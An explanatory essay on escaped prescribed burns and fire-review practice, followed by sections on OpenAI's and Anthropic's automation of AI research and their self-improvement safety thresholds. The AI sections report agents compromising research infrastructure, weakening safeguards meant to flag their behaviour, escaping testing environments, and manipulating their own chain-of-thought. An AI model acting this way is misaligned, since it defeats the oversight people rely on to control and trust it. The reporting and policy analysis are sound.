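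A quiet site is much better evidence that the fire is out once the snow has melted, someone has dug into the piles or measured their temperature, and the search has covered the interior as well as the edge. The most informative time to check is a warm, dry, windy day, when any remaining heat should be easiest to detect. The fire is also most likely to escape on such a day, so the crew needs to be there with water. Heavy rain makes it less likely that any heat has survived. In August 2022, managers of the combined New Mexico fire had "high confidence" that no heat remained, based on heavy monsoon rain and a month of monitoring, according to InciWeb. They still did not declare it out, and had yet to classify it as controlled, a step beyond contained.

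Containment is a judgment about a fire's edge, so a contained fire may not be out. On April 11, a firefighter at Calf Canyon could have truthfully said that there was a line around the fire and no heat near that line. The Lower North Fork crew could have said much the same about their fire on Monday morning.

### Infrared, longer patrols and triggers

Some of the people at Lower North Fork suggested using heat-seeking devices during mop-up. The reviewers recommended patrolling burns near homes until little or no heat remained, and basing mop-up standards on the amount of fuel burned and the predicted weather. The U.S. Forest Service, a separate agency, adopted similar measures after its own escapes in 2022. Its *New Approaches to Prescribed Fire* describes the changes at the Carson National Forest in northern New Mexico, where crews now use infrared sensors to look for hidden heat and long-term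 patrol plans must stay in place until someone declares the fire out. On the Santa Fe National Forest, where both of the 2022 pile fires began, firefighters check piles with handheld thermal devices and drones, according to the Rio Rancho Observer's *Forest Service to blame for Cerro Pelado Fire near Jemez Springs*.

When the weather changed in spring 2023 and snow began to melt around a set of burned piles, crews in the Carson forest also increased their patrols, although they had found no heat. The district ranger said they would not call the fire out until the snow around the piles had melted and crews had checked them thoroughly, according to NM Fire Info's *Crews Continue to Patrol Willow Piles Prescribed Fire* (2023).

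Tying patrols to the weather is probably the most useful of these changes, because a forecast can give more warning than a patrol can. At Lower North Fork, the red flag warning came a full day before the embers began to move. Once they did, the crew had less than two hours before it lost control of the fire, and for the first hour it thought it had enough people. A trigger based on the forecast also works when the patrol has seen nothing wrong, provided that earlier mop-up does not cancel it, but it depends on good weather data. Wildfire Today reported that two nearby weather stations were wrongly set for wet conditions in March 2012, which made the fire danger indices inaccurate for much of the month.

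Infrared checks help crews declare a fire out with some confidence, but they would not necessarily have stopped Calf Canyon. An infrared flight found that fire 11 days before it escaped, and crews had a line around it the next day. They still had to dig out the heat and extinguish it, while a much larger fire four miles away presumably needed most of the available crews.

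## How often burns escape, and what happened when the Forest Service stopped burning

Investigators studied Cerro Grande, Las Dispensas and the other fires because they escaped, so those cases cannot show how often burns escape. Calculating the escape rate requires a count of all burns, including the many that went well.

The best-known figure comes from the U.S. Forest Service's (2022) national review after the New Mexico fires. Of the agency's roughly 4,500 burns a year, 99.84 percent go according to plan. The remaining 0.16 percent is about seven burns a year, or one in 625.

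The 0.16 percent rate has a reliable denominator, since the agency plans and records its own burns, but it is less clear which burns count as failures. *Temporal and spatial pattern analysis of escaped prescribed fires in California* (Li, Baijnath-Rodino and colleagues, 2025) treats the figure as an escape rate, though it probably covers only declared wildfires.

The national escape rate is also an average over very different places. Prescribed burns have covered only about 44,000 acres a year across the western states since 2000, according to Stanford's *Prescribed burns could cut California wildfire smoke by 10%* (2026). The Forest Service burns 1.3 million acres a year nationally. The two figures come from different data, but they suggest that most of the agency's burning happens outside the West. If a tenth of its burns were in the West and produced half the escapes, the western rate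 would be 0.8 percent, five times the national rate.

### California, 1991 to 2020

Li and colleagues combined several databases and found records of 4,679 prescribed burns and 310 escapes in California over 30 years. They warn against dividing escapes by burns, which would give a rate of 6.6 percent, about 40 times the Forest Service's. Their reason is that the two sets of records do not cover the same fires. The burn records come mainly from government agencies, while the escape records also include fires lit by farmers and other landowners. A farmer who burns a field without trouble may leave no record, but an escape that brings the fire department is much more likely to be recorded.

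The numbers for cropland show how badly this can distort a rate:

| Land | Recorded burns | Recorded escapes | Escapes divided by burns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 531 | 163 | 31% |
| Other land | 4,148 | 147 | 3.5% |
| All | 4,679 | 310 | 6.6% |

It is hard to believe that nearly a third of crop burns escape. Li and colleagues conclude that burning cropland is riskier than burning forest. That may be true, since private landowners often follow looser procedures, but missing records could produce the same pattern, and crop burns are the most likely to be missing from the records.

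The seasonal results are more useful. People did most of their burning in the fall, with October the busiest month, but escapes peaked in spring. Li and colleagues found that burns just before the wildfire season were more likely to escape than burns just after it, and that the escaped fires grew larger. Their model estimated the highest risk in July and August, but with a lot of uncertainty. The seasonal comparison can be reliable even with incomplete records, as long as they are about equally incomplete in spring and fall. The result also makes physical sense, because a May burn can leave heat behind just before a dry summer. Cerro Grande and Las Dispensas were both spring burns.

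Li and colleagues also name wind speed as the main environmental factor. In their regression, each extra meter per second raises the odds of an escape by about 17 percent, but they used each site's average wind over several years, not the wind on the day of the burn. The result therefore suggests that escapes are more common in windy places, but provides little evidence about the risk of burning on a windy day. The regression also measures wind in meters per second, rainfall in inches and slope in degrees, so the size of the wind coefficient doesn't show that wind is the most important factor.

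They also found that areas with more prescribed burning tended to have fewer escapes. Practice may explain this, but farming areas where uneventful burns go unrecorded would appear to have many escapes and little burning even if people there were just as skilled.

### How a low escape rate can hide a large risk

Three of the 310 California escapes burned more than 5,000 acres each, and about 26,400 acres together. Li and colleagues left them out of their analysis of burned area because they would have skewed it. That is reasonable in a study of seasonal patterns, but an estimate of damage has to include them. The combined New Mexico fire of 2022 was about 13 times as large as these three together.

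A made-up example with the Forest Service's rate shows the effect on costs. Over ten years, the agency lights 45,000 burns on 13 million acres, and 72 escape. Suppose 71 of these cause $500,000 in damage each, and one causes $1 billion, about as much as Cerro Grande:

| | Escapes | Total damage | Damage per acre burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small escapes | 71 | $35.5 million | $3 |
| Disaster | 1 | $1 billion | $77 |
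| Total | 72 | $1.04 billion | $80 |

One escape accounts for about 97 percent of the damage. The damage totals $80 an acre, almost half of the roughly $170 that Stanford estimates it costs to treat an acre in California. An agency that prevented half of the small escapes would cut its escape rate nearly in half but its expected damage by less than 2 percent. To reduce the damage much, it would have to make disasters rarer, for example by being stricter about burns upwind of towns.

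The record is also weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. If disasters happen independently and once every ten years on average, 37 percent of decades will have none, so a program could be running this risk and still have a clean ten-year record.

### What recurs across escapes

In 2005, Deirdre Dether analyzed thirty escaped burns and near misses. Dether and Black (2006), in *Learning from escaped prescribed fires*, then examined escapes for lessons about "high reliability", the ability of some organizations, such as aircraft carrier crews, to do dangerous work with few accidents. A central idea in that field is to treat small problems as warnings even when they cause no harm.

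The U.S. Forest Service team's 2022 national review offers the broadest comparison, listing 16 contributing factors. At least ten were present at Las Dispensas, including underrated complexity, an unrepresentative test fire and contingency crews that were too far away. That fire was fresh in the team's mind, but the team also called underrated complexity a common theme for at least 20 years, since about the time of Cerro Grande.

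Some of the factors concern timing. Crews may start early in the day to avoid the hot, dry end of the prescription, then reach it sooner than they expected. Officials often declare an escaped burn a wildfire too late, which slows the response. The team thought officials delayed because they feared bad consequences for declaring one. The team did not report how many escapes involved each factor, so we can't tell which factors were most common.

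The team also looked for causes in how the agency works. It described the burn boss as the "single point of success or failure", and thought that agency administrators tended to leave managing risk to the people on the ground. Because the agency measures its work in acres treated, staff may choose easier burns and get little practice with hard ones. People who repeatedly make small departures from a burn plan without harm may also come to see them as normal. All but the last of these causes are about how managers assign and reward work, which a local investigation of one fire may not be able to change.

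### Whether reviews prevent escapes

When a prescribed burn is declared a wildfire, agencies review it, assuming that people will learn from the findings. Black, Thomas and Saveland (2011) question that assumption in *Learning from escaped prescribed fire reviews*. Citing David Garvin, an expert on how organizations learn, they argue that people have learned a lesson only when they behave differently on the ground, so explaining an error is not enough.

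In *Using Escaped Prescribed Fire Reviews to Improve Organizational Learning*, Black, Saveland and colleagues (2012) reported that nobody had systematically checked whether reviews led to learning. In 2011 they held five two-day workshops with 67 people from the prescribed fire community, 80 percent of whom had taken part in a review. The participants thought that individuals and burn crews learned most during or immediately after an escape. The formal review process seemed to serve senior administrators almost exclusively. A national fire official at the Bureau of Land Management complained that reviews are meant to find planning deficiencies and that "there's nothing about the learning piece."

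The workshops recorded what participants believed about learning, not whether escapes became rarer. The participants had also volunteered, and none represented state or local fire organizations. But the Forest Service team similarly found in 2022 that individuals and local offices applied lessons, which rarely spread more widely.

Garvin's test may also be too easy to pass. After Cerro Grande, federal agencies made the go/no-go checklist mandatory. The burn boss at Las Dispensas completed it, so people had changed their behavior, but the fire still escaped. Showing that reviews work would require evidence that they reduce escapes or the damage from them.

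None of these studies does that. It would be difficult with one or two years of data, because the number of escapes varies by chance. An agency that averages 7.2 escapes a year would have three or fewer in about one year out of 14 even if nothing had improved. A drop from 36 escapes in five years to 18 in the next five would be fairly convincing, provided the agency kept the same definition of an escape and a similar mix of burns. In California, recorded escapes rose between 2010 and 2020, but Li and colleagues attribute much of the increase to better records. There is no good evidence yet on whether reviews have made escapes rarer.

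### The 2022 pause

On May 20, 2022, while the New Mexico fire was still burning, Forest Service chief Randy Moore stopped all prescribed burning in the national forests for 90 days. He cited the damage from recent escapes and a growing recognition that drought and climate change were making fires behave in unfamiliar ways. The pause lasted until September, when the review team finished its work and Moore let burning resume on seven conditions:

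1. Before using any burn plan, including one for burning piles, staff must check it and its complexity rating against current conditions. The agency administrator must certify the result.
2. The administrator, the burn boss and the official responsible for wildfire response must hold a standard briefing before ignition. The administrator and burn boss must talk again at set points, such as after the test fire and before releasing crews.
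3. The administrator may authorize ignition for only 24 hours at a time, and must consider drought, neighboring vegetation and the forecast for the next seven to ten days. For burns of moderate or high complexity, a minimum contingency force must be within 30 minutes. A patrol plan must cover the whole period until someone declares the fire out.
4. The burn boss must record whether everything in the authorization still holds at the site, and must assess the crew's fatigue, experience and pressure to perform.
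5. An administrator must be present in the national forest for every high-complexity burn and must visit the fireline. For moderate-complexity burns, an administrator must be present in the forest for 30 to 40 percent.
6. Before a forest resumes burning, its managers must go over the review with everyone involved in prescribed fire.
7. The chief must appoint a national official to oversee these changes.

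Several of the conditions address what went wrong in New Mexico. According to Lohmann, the ranger had authorized the Las Dispensas burn on March 24 for any day in April. Under the new rule, the ranger would have had to authorize it again after seeing the April 6 forecast. The 30-minute rule would also have applied, because the district had rated the burn as moderately complex. The longer forecast and the patrol plan should help with fires that flare up again days or weeks after ignition.

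The conditions are weaker on independence and pressure. None of them requires a reviewer from outside the local office, and the burn boss must assess the pressure on the crew while under the same pressure. The agency kept its plan to treat up to 20 million additional acres of national forest over ten years. The review also set no seasonal limits, as Lohmann noted, although New Mexico's governor had criticized the agency for burning in the windy spring.

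The team also suggested studying every escape that crews catch before it becomes a declared wildfire, though it did not make this a condition for resuming burns. These escapes can reveal the same mistakes as a disaster but do much less damage.

### What the pause cost

Nobody seems to have published how many acres the Forest Service would have burned without the pause. If it spread its burning evenly over the year, stopping for about three and a half months would have left roughly 370,000 acres unburned. At the usual escape rate, burning that much would have led to about two escapes. Both figures are probably too high, because agencies do most of their burning outside the summer, but the escape rate that summer might have been above average in the dry parts of the West.

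The national pause also stopped burning in places without New Mexico's drought. Matt Hurteau, a forest management expert in New Mexico, told Source New Mexico that crews could have burned safely in wetter parts of the country, according to Lohmann. He also worried that more rules for experienced burn bosses would make it harder to protect forests. A regional pause would have let some of this burning continue, but if the agency's plans and supervision were at fault, as the review later found, the problem was not confined to one region.

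Pauses are common after escapes, and Dether and Black warned in 2006 that they limit what federal agencies can accomplish. Pauses may also add to the pressure that contributes to escapes. A safety pause would presumably leave staff with a backlog, as the shutdown and the pandemic did before Las Dispensas, unless managers lowered their targets to match. This is an inference, since no one appears to have tested whether escapes rise after a pause.

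### The danger of not burning

The case for burning is that the fuel will probably burn eventually and a planned fire does less harm than a wildfire. Western agencies have done too little prescribed burning to test this directly on a large scale, so Higuera-Mendieta and Burke studied mild wildfires instead. They mapped the severity of more than 1,000 California fires from 2000 to 2021 and measured how a mild fire changed the later risk, both where it had burned and on unburned land nearby. They combined these results with estimates of the smoke from each fire.

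Besides the 92 percent drop in the probability of very severe fire, the study found benefits up to five kilometers beyond the burned area, though these were perhaps half as large, according to Stanford. National Forest Advocates, an advocacy group, reports that in conifer forests the probability of any later wildfire fell by nearly 53 percent in the first year. In shrubland, the effect faded within four years, and the study found no clear reduction in very severe fires.

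Higuera-Mendieta and Burke then simulated what would have happened if California had burned 500,000 acres of conifer forest every year from 2010, about four times what people now burn across all the state's wildlands. Smoke pollution would have risen by about half in the early years, which happened to have few wildfires. Total smoke could have fallen below the actual level as early as the fourth year, and would have been about 10 percent lower over the decade. The air quality benefits would have been about five times the harm from the extra smoke.

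Most of the reduction came in 2020 and 2021, the state's worst smoke years on record. Burning therefore provides most of its benefit in a few extreme years, much as a few extreme fires cause most of the damage from escapes. A pause in burning can seem harmless for several years, until a bad fire season comes and the untreated forest burns.

The simulation adds fires that stay mild, so the five-to-one ratio appears to leave out the damage from escapes. The ratio also leaves out the direct cost of treatment, and the study did not estimate effects on health.

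Studies of actual burns find benefits too. Kelp and colleagues found that later wildfires were 16 percent less severe on average on treated land than on the untreated land beside it (Stanford, 2025). This is consistent with the 92 percent figure, because a modest drop in average severity can go with a large drop in the most extreme fires. A University of California, Davis, study found that giant sequoias in treated areas were about four times as likely to survive wildfire, according to *The key to protecting California's giant sequoias from wildfire* (Chang, 2026). *Prescribed Burns Saved Thousands of Giant Sequoias* (Kerlin, 2026) reports that thousands more sequoias would have died in the fires of 2020 and 2021 without earlier burns.

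The evidence on smoke is more contested. *Evaluating differential air quality impacts of prescribed fire and wildfire* (2026), which covers California, Florida and Georgia, concludes that strategic burning can significantly reduce people's exposure to smoke. Another paper's title states its conclusion: *Prescribed fire generally does not reduce net smoke emissions*. Both could be right, because a burn that produces as much smoke as it prevents can still reduce exposure if the wind carries its smoke away from cities.

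The evidence supports a large, sustained burning program in western conifer forests, but it is much weaker for shrubland. It also does not justify lighting a particular fire when conditions are doubtful. Canceling one burn usually does little harm if the crew can do it later, while stopping a whole program for years could do a lot of harm.

### Lawsuits, insurance and rapid suppression

People who light a fire that escapes can expect lawsuits and blame. If they decide not to burn and a wildfire comes through years later, few people will connect the two. This gives them a reason to burn less than would be best for everyone, especially since many of the benefits go to their neighbors.

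In 2016, strong wind revived a smoldering prescribed burn south of Reno, Nevada, and the fire destroyed or damaged 24 homes. A jury found the state grossly negligent, and lawyers for 105 plaintiffs reached a tentative $25 million settlement, according to Insurance Journal (2019). That money would pay for treating about 147,000 acres at $170 an acre.

The Forest Service team thought in 2022 that liability was a smaller obstacle than people generally believed. But it was writing about a federal agency, and private burners may have to find and pay for their own insurance. Dickie (2026), in *Are Multibillion-Dollar Wildfire Payouts Undermining Efforts to Make Forests Less Flammable?*, reported in November that burners saw possible lawsuits and rising insurance rates as obstacles. As one remedy, Texas's state forest service started a liability insurance program for qualified burn managers in September,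 according to Insurance Journal's *Texas A&M Forest Service Launches Prescribed Burn Manager Insurance Program* (2026). Insurance can keep one escape from ruining a careful burner, but if premiums don't depend on how people burn, it also weakens their incentive to be careful.

A 2025 executive order included prescribed fire among the ways agencies should prevent wildfires, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). But the Trump administration has also revived a policy of putting out all wildfires quickly, which *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly* (Bellisle and Brown, 2026) described as previously discredited.

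Quick suppression protects people and property from the immediate fire, but it also puts out the mild wildfires that Higuera-Mendieta and Burke found beneficial. Víctor Resco de Dios, a forestry researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study assesses benefits of prescribed forest fires for air pollution* (2026), concluded from their study that managers should instead let some low-intensity fires burn or steer them to where they can do good. If crews put out every fire they can, the fires they fail to stop will mostly be those that start in the worst weather. Prescribed burns would then have to remove more of the fuel, while many of the people qualified to light them are busy fighting wildfires.

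## OpenAI's step-by-step automation of its research

OpenAI is automating its own research in stages and has set a date for each. In October 2025, CEO Sam Altman predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. On September 6, 2026, the company announced that it had reached the first goal.

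### The intern and the researcher

OpenAI's September announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The definition of the second stage is looser than that of the first, and neither includes a test or a passing score. OpenAI wants an automated researcher that can work under human supervision to advance both AI and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, has described "a whole research lab in a data center", according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). Such a lab would presumably define many of its own tasks, unlike an intern, who carries out a task that someone else has defined.

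OpenAI decides whether it has reached each stage. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had chosen and defined the target itself and graded its own results. Much of the evidence it published measures how much its agents work. By mid-August, OpenAI's coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer) were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek noted that this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day that an agent spends on a dead end adds as much to the total as a day that produces a finding.

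People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. But OpenAI measured the amount of text, and a plan can be short, so this share may understate the agents' influence on planning.

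Some human involvement is already declining, though no one has announced a new stage. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions. This saves time, but the sessions may also have helped people notice when several experiments were failing in the same odd way.

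### What the agents finish without help

OpenAI published more detailed figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

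These figures are estimates from real work, not scores on a fixed test. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether other agents had succeeded at their tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The November comparison used an updated method, so the two reports' figures may not be directly comparable.

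OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The figures overstate the agents' improvement if researchers learned to delegate the kinds of work that agents do well, and understate it if researchers grew more confident and delegated harder work. The doubling since March is large enough that the agents have probably improved, but how much is uncertain.

The reported figures also cover only tasks of up to eight hours, although an intern is supposed to handle some tasks that take a few days. In the September report, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. That is compatible with working "under human direction", so OpenAI's claim may be correct, though modest.

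For safety, it matters how the other 54 percent of the shorter tasks turned out. If an agent gets stuck and needs help, a researcher loses some time, but a wrong result that looks right can do more damage because other people and agents may build on it. The published percentages do not separate these outcomes, and leaving out uncertain cases could hide some of the wrong results that look right.

### How one weak step limits a chain of work

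To improve a model, researchers must think of a change, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch errors and unsafe behavior during training, and add the successful ideas to a main training run. OpenAI notes that failure at any step can hold back the whole loop.

Suppose that a piece of research has five steps and that success at each is independent of the others. The chance that an agent completes all five unaided is then the product of the five success rates. OpenAI's highest and lowest reported rates can serve as an illustration, although they describe kinds of tasks and not successive steps of one project:

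| Success rate at four steps | Success rate at the fifth step | Average of the five | Chance of completing the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 25% | 68% | 10% |
| 100% | 25% | 85% | 25% |
| 79% | 79% | 79% | 31% |

Making the agent perfect at the four easier steps raises the chance of completing the chain to 25 percent. Bringing only the weak step up to match the others raises that chance to 31 percent, even though the average success rate improves less. A company that tracked the average could therefore miss the improvement that matters most. Uneven ability can hold back full automation for a long time and then suddenly stop holding it back.

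Retrying makes the weak step less of an obstacle. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time has a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. But retrying helps only if a person or a test can tell the good attempt from the bad ones. Code that serves models is fairly easy to check, because researchers can test whether it runs quickly and correctly. Judging whether an experiment was worth running, or whether its result means what the agent thinks, is much harder. If researchers hand those judgments to an agent without a reliable check, errors can pass into the next round of work.

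For now, researchers handle the steps that agents do badly, which keeps people involved and limits how fast the loop can run. The agents built their current record under this arrangement, with researchers choosing which tasks to delegate and often correcting the agents along the way. We can therefore infer little from a good result about how the agents would do with the whole chain. Their record is a bit like a test fire in light fuel, though OpenAI does not make this comparison.

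### The self-improvement thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy on AI abilities that could cause severe harm, defined there as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The latest published version dates from April 15, 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. The company still used it in September to rate a new model.

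The framework has two capability thresholds for AI self-improvement, meaning levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards:

| Level | Definition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | An effect "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
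| Critical | A model "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)" | OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

Either of two signs is enough for a Critical rating. The early sign is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". In OpenAI's example, a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 would have to take only about four weeks.

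The late sign is a speed-up that would take about three months to confirm. At four weeks a generation, OpenAI's models would improve by about three generations in that time. A management action point on a burn is supposed to leave the crew time to act before the fire reaches the houses, but the late sign might not leave OpenAI enough time. The early sign could give more warning, but the framework does not specify how much better than human scientists an agent must be, or at what.

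The High threshold requires little by comparison. Its entry for self-improvement lists only security controls, while for a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, the framework also calls for safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before employees use it on a large scale. But elsewhere the framework calls for a report on safeguards against misaligned models once a model is rated High or Critical in any category.

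The first stage of OpenAI's plan sounds a lot like the High threshold, since both describe an assistant for researchers. In December 2025, OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex below High on self-improvement. The September announcement of the intern did not include a new rating. The goal for 2028 is close to the Critical threshold, although a researcher that works under human supervision might fall short of full automation. OpenAI has therefore scheduled a system that may be near the point where its own policy would require it to stop until it has specified stronger safeguards.

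An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the tests and recommends what to do. The group considers the test scores, but they do not determine its recommendation. It may ask for outside opinions but does not have to. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

The framework's main text sets no expiry date for an approval. OpenAI must reassess when it deploys a new frontier model, when an agent substantially extends what its systems can do, even if only employees use it, or when conditions change so much that an earlier assessment no longer applies. Letting an existing model take over one more stage of the research might count as such a change, but the framework's examples don't include it. An authorization to light a prescribed burn, by contrast, expires on a set date whether or not anyone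 notices a change.

The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. The company would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. This is understandable for a company in a race, but the burn rules become stricter when fires elsewhere are straining the country's crews, requiring a higher official to approve a burn.

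### OpenAI's reasons for going ahead

OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper, so that more people benefit from it. It also argues that an automated AI researcher could do safety research, secure critical infrastructure and defend people against dangerous AI agents. But it writes that these benefits "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is another name for the AI research loop.

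In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) considers defense the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and he thinks there is only a short time to use the best available models to protect important systems. He also believes OpenAI can stay at the frontier only by working toward recursive self-improvement. He argues that progress on safety has often depended on progress in AI generally. For example, better reasoning models made it possible to monitor a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers.

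The defense argument resembles the case for prescribed burning. Researchers have measured how much burning reduces the severity of later wildfires, but Pachocki does not estimate how much safer a more capable defensive system would make people, or how much danger building it would add.

He also says OpenAI's evaluations suggest that it can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning. He does not think any company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published this warning alongside its evidence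 of acceleration.

OpenAI promises to slow down or stop when it can't make a system safe enough, and there is one example of it doing so. In July 2026 it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, in an incident that also affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on its latest models intended for release.

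A more limited restriction in August had less effect on the overall pace. After early signs that its new Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the analyzed training work fell by 59 percent. Researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of that decline, which implies that the total computing power used for this work fell by only about 2 percent. Restricting one model may be sensible if that model is the danger, but it does little to slow a research program that can use the same computers for other work.

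Stopping could also become harder as researchers depend more on agents. When a survey for the November report asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, according to EconoTimes.

### What critics find missing

Fortune (2026) reported that after the July incident, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that OpenAI needed to explain how its Critical threshold for cybersecurity worked if a model could break out and attack another company without reaching it. OpenAI did rate Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on September 1, in *Path to Astra*. Wildeford's objection applies at least as strongly to self-improvement, where "superhuman" is even harder to measure than the ability to break into a computer.

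Monitoring is another weak point. OpenAI expanded its monitoring coverage after the July incident, which suggests that the earlier coverage was incomplete. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in an October incident report that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. An agent that does research may therefore also affect the systems supposed to monitor it.

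California sued OpenAI in November, alleging at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped their testing environments, EconoTimes reported. The state wants a court to impose safeguards.

OpenAI agrees that some of the rules are missing. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was then still working on a framework for this. It later proposed that all leading developers show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing a series of shared thresholds, because a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal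 does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.

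## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

OpenAI announced its automated intern without publishing a new rating for self-improvement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a comparable threshold in its safety policy. In November 2026, it told prospective investors that it had met that threshold.

### How the policy defines a doubling

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", has three parts:

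- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The baseline is whichever is faster: the rate it would expect without much help from AI, or the best rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
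- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A company progressing at double the rate would gain 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since it rewrote the policy in February. Some readers had taken the February wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic (2026) specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities. In July it added that progress must speed up, so the threshold is not met if help from AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. This requirement makes sense for detecting a runaway loop, but it means Anthropic could hand most of its research to AI without meeting the threshold. Anthropic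 concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The words "or expect" matter because the evidence arrives late. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already over. If Anthropic waited for a full year of scores at double speed, two years' worth of progress at the ordinary rate would occur before it acted. A forecast can give earlier warning, as it could have at Lower North Fork, but outsiders can't check a company's private forecast as they can a score.

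### What the policy requires at the threshold

The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans are to:

- fund ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including misbehavior by employees or by AI systems;
- test Claude's behavior systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings;
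- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish risk reports on all of this, which at least one outside expert will review.

These are useful measures, but meeting the threshold does not necessarily set them in motion. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April.

The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that its models will not significantly help anyone, including attackers backed by a major state and employees with full access, cause a catastrophe. It should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves. By then AI systems may be doing much of the safety analysis, so the policy calls for considering whether they have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

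Anthropic's reason is that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Until February, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic now promises to delay development, if necessary, in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a model past the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. As Anthropic argues, a pause by one company may achieve least in such a race, but the danger is also likely to be greatest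 then.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The main outside evidence on whether research had doubled in speed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5 by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The work at Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mainly to analyze data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

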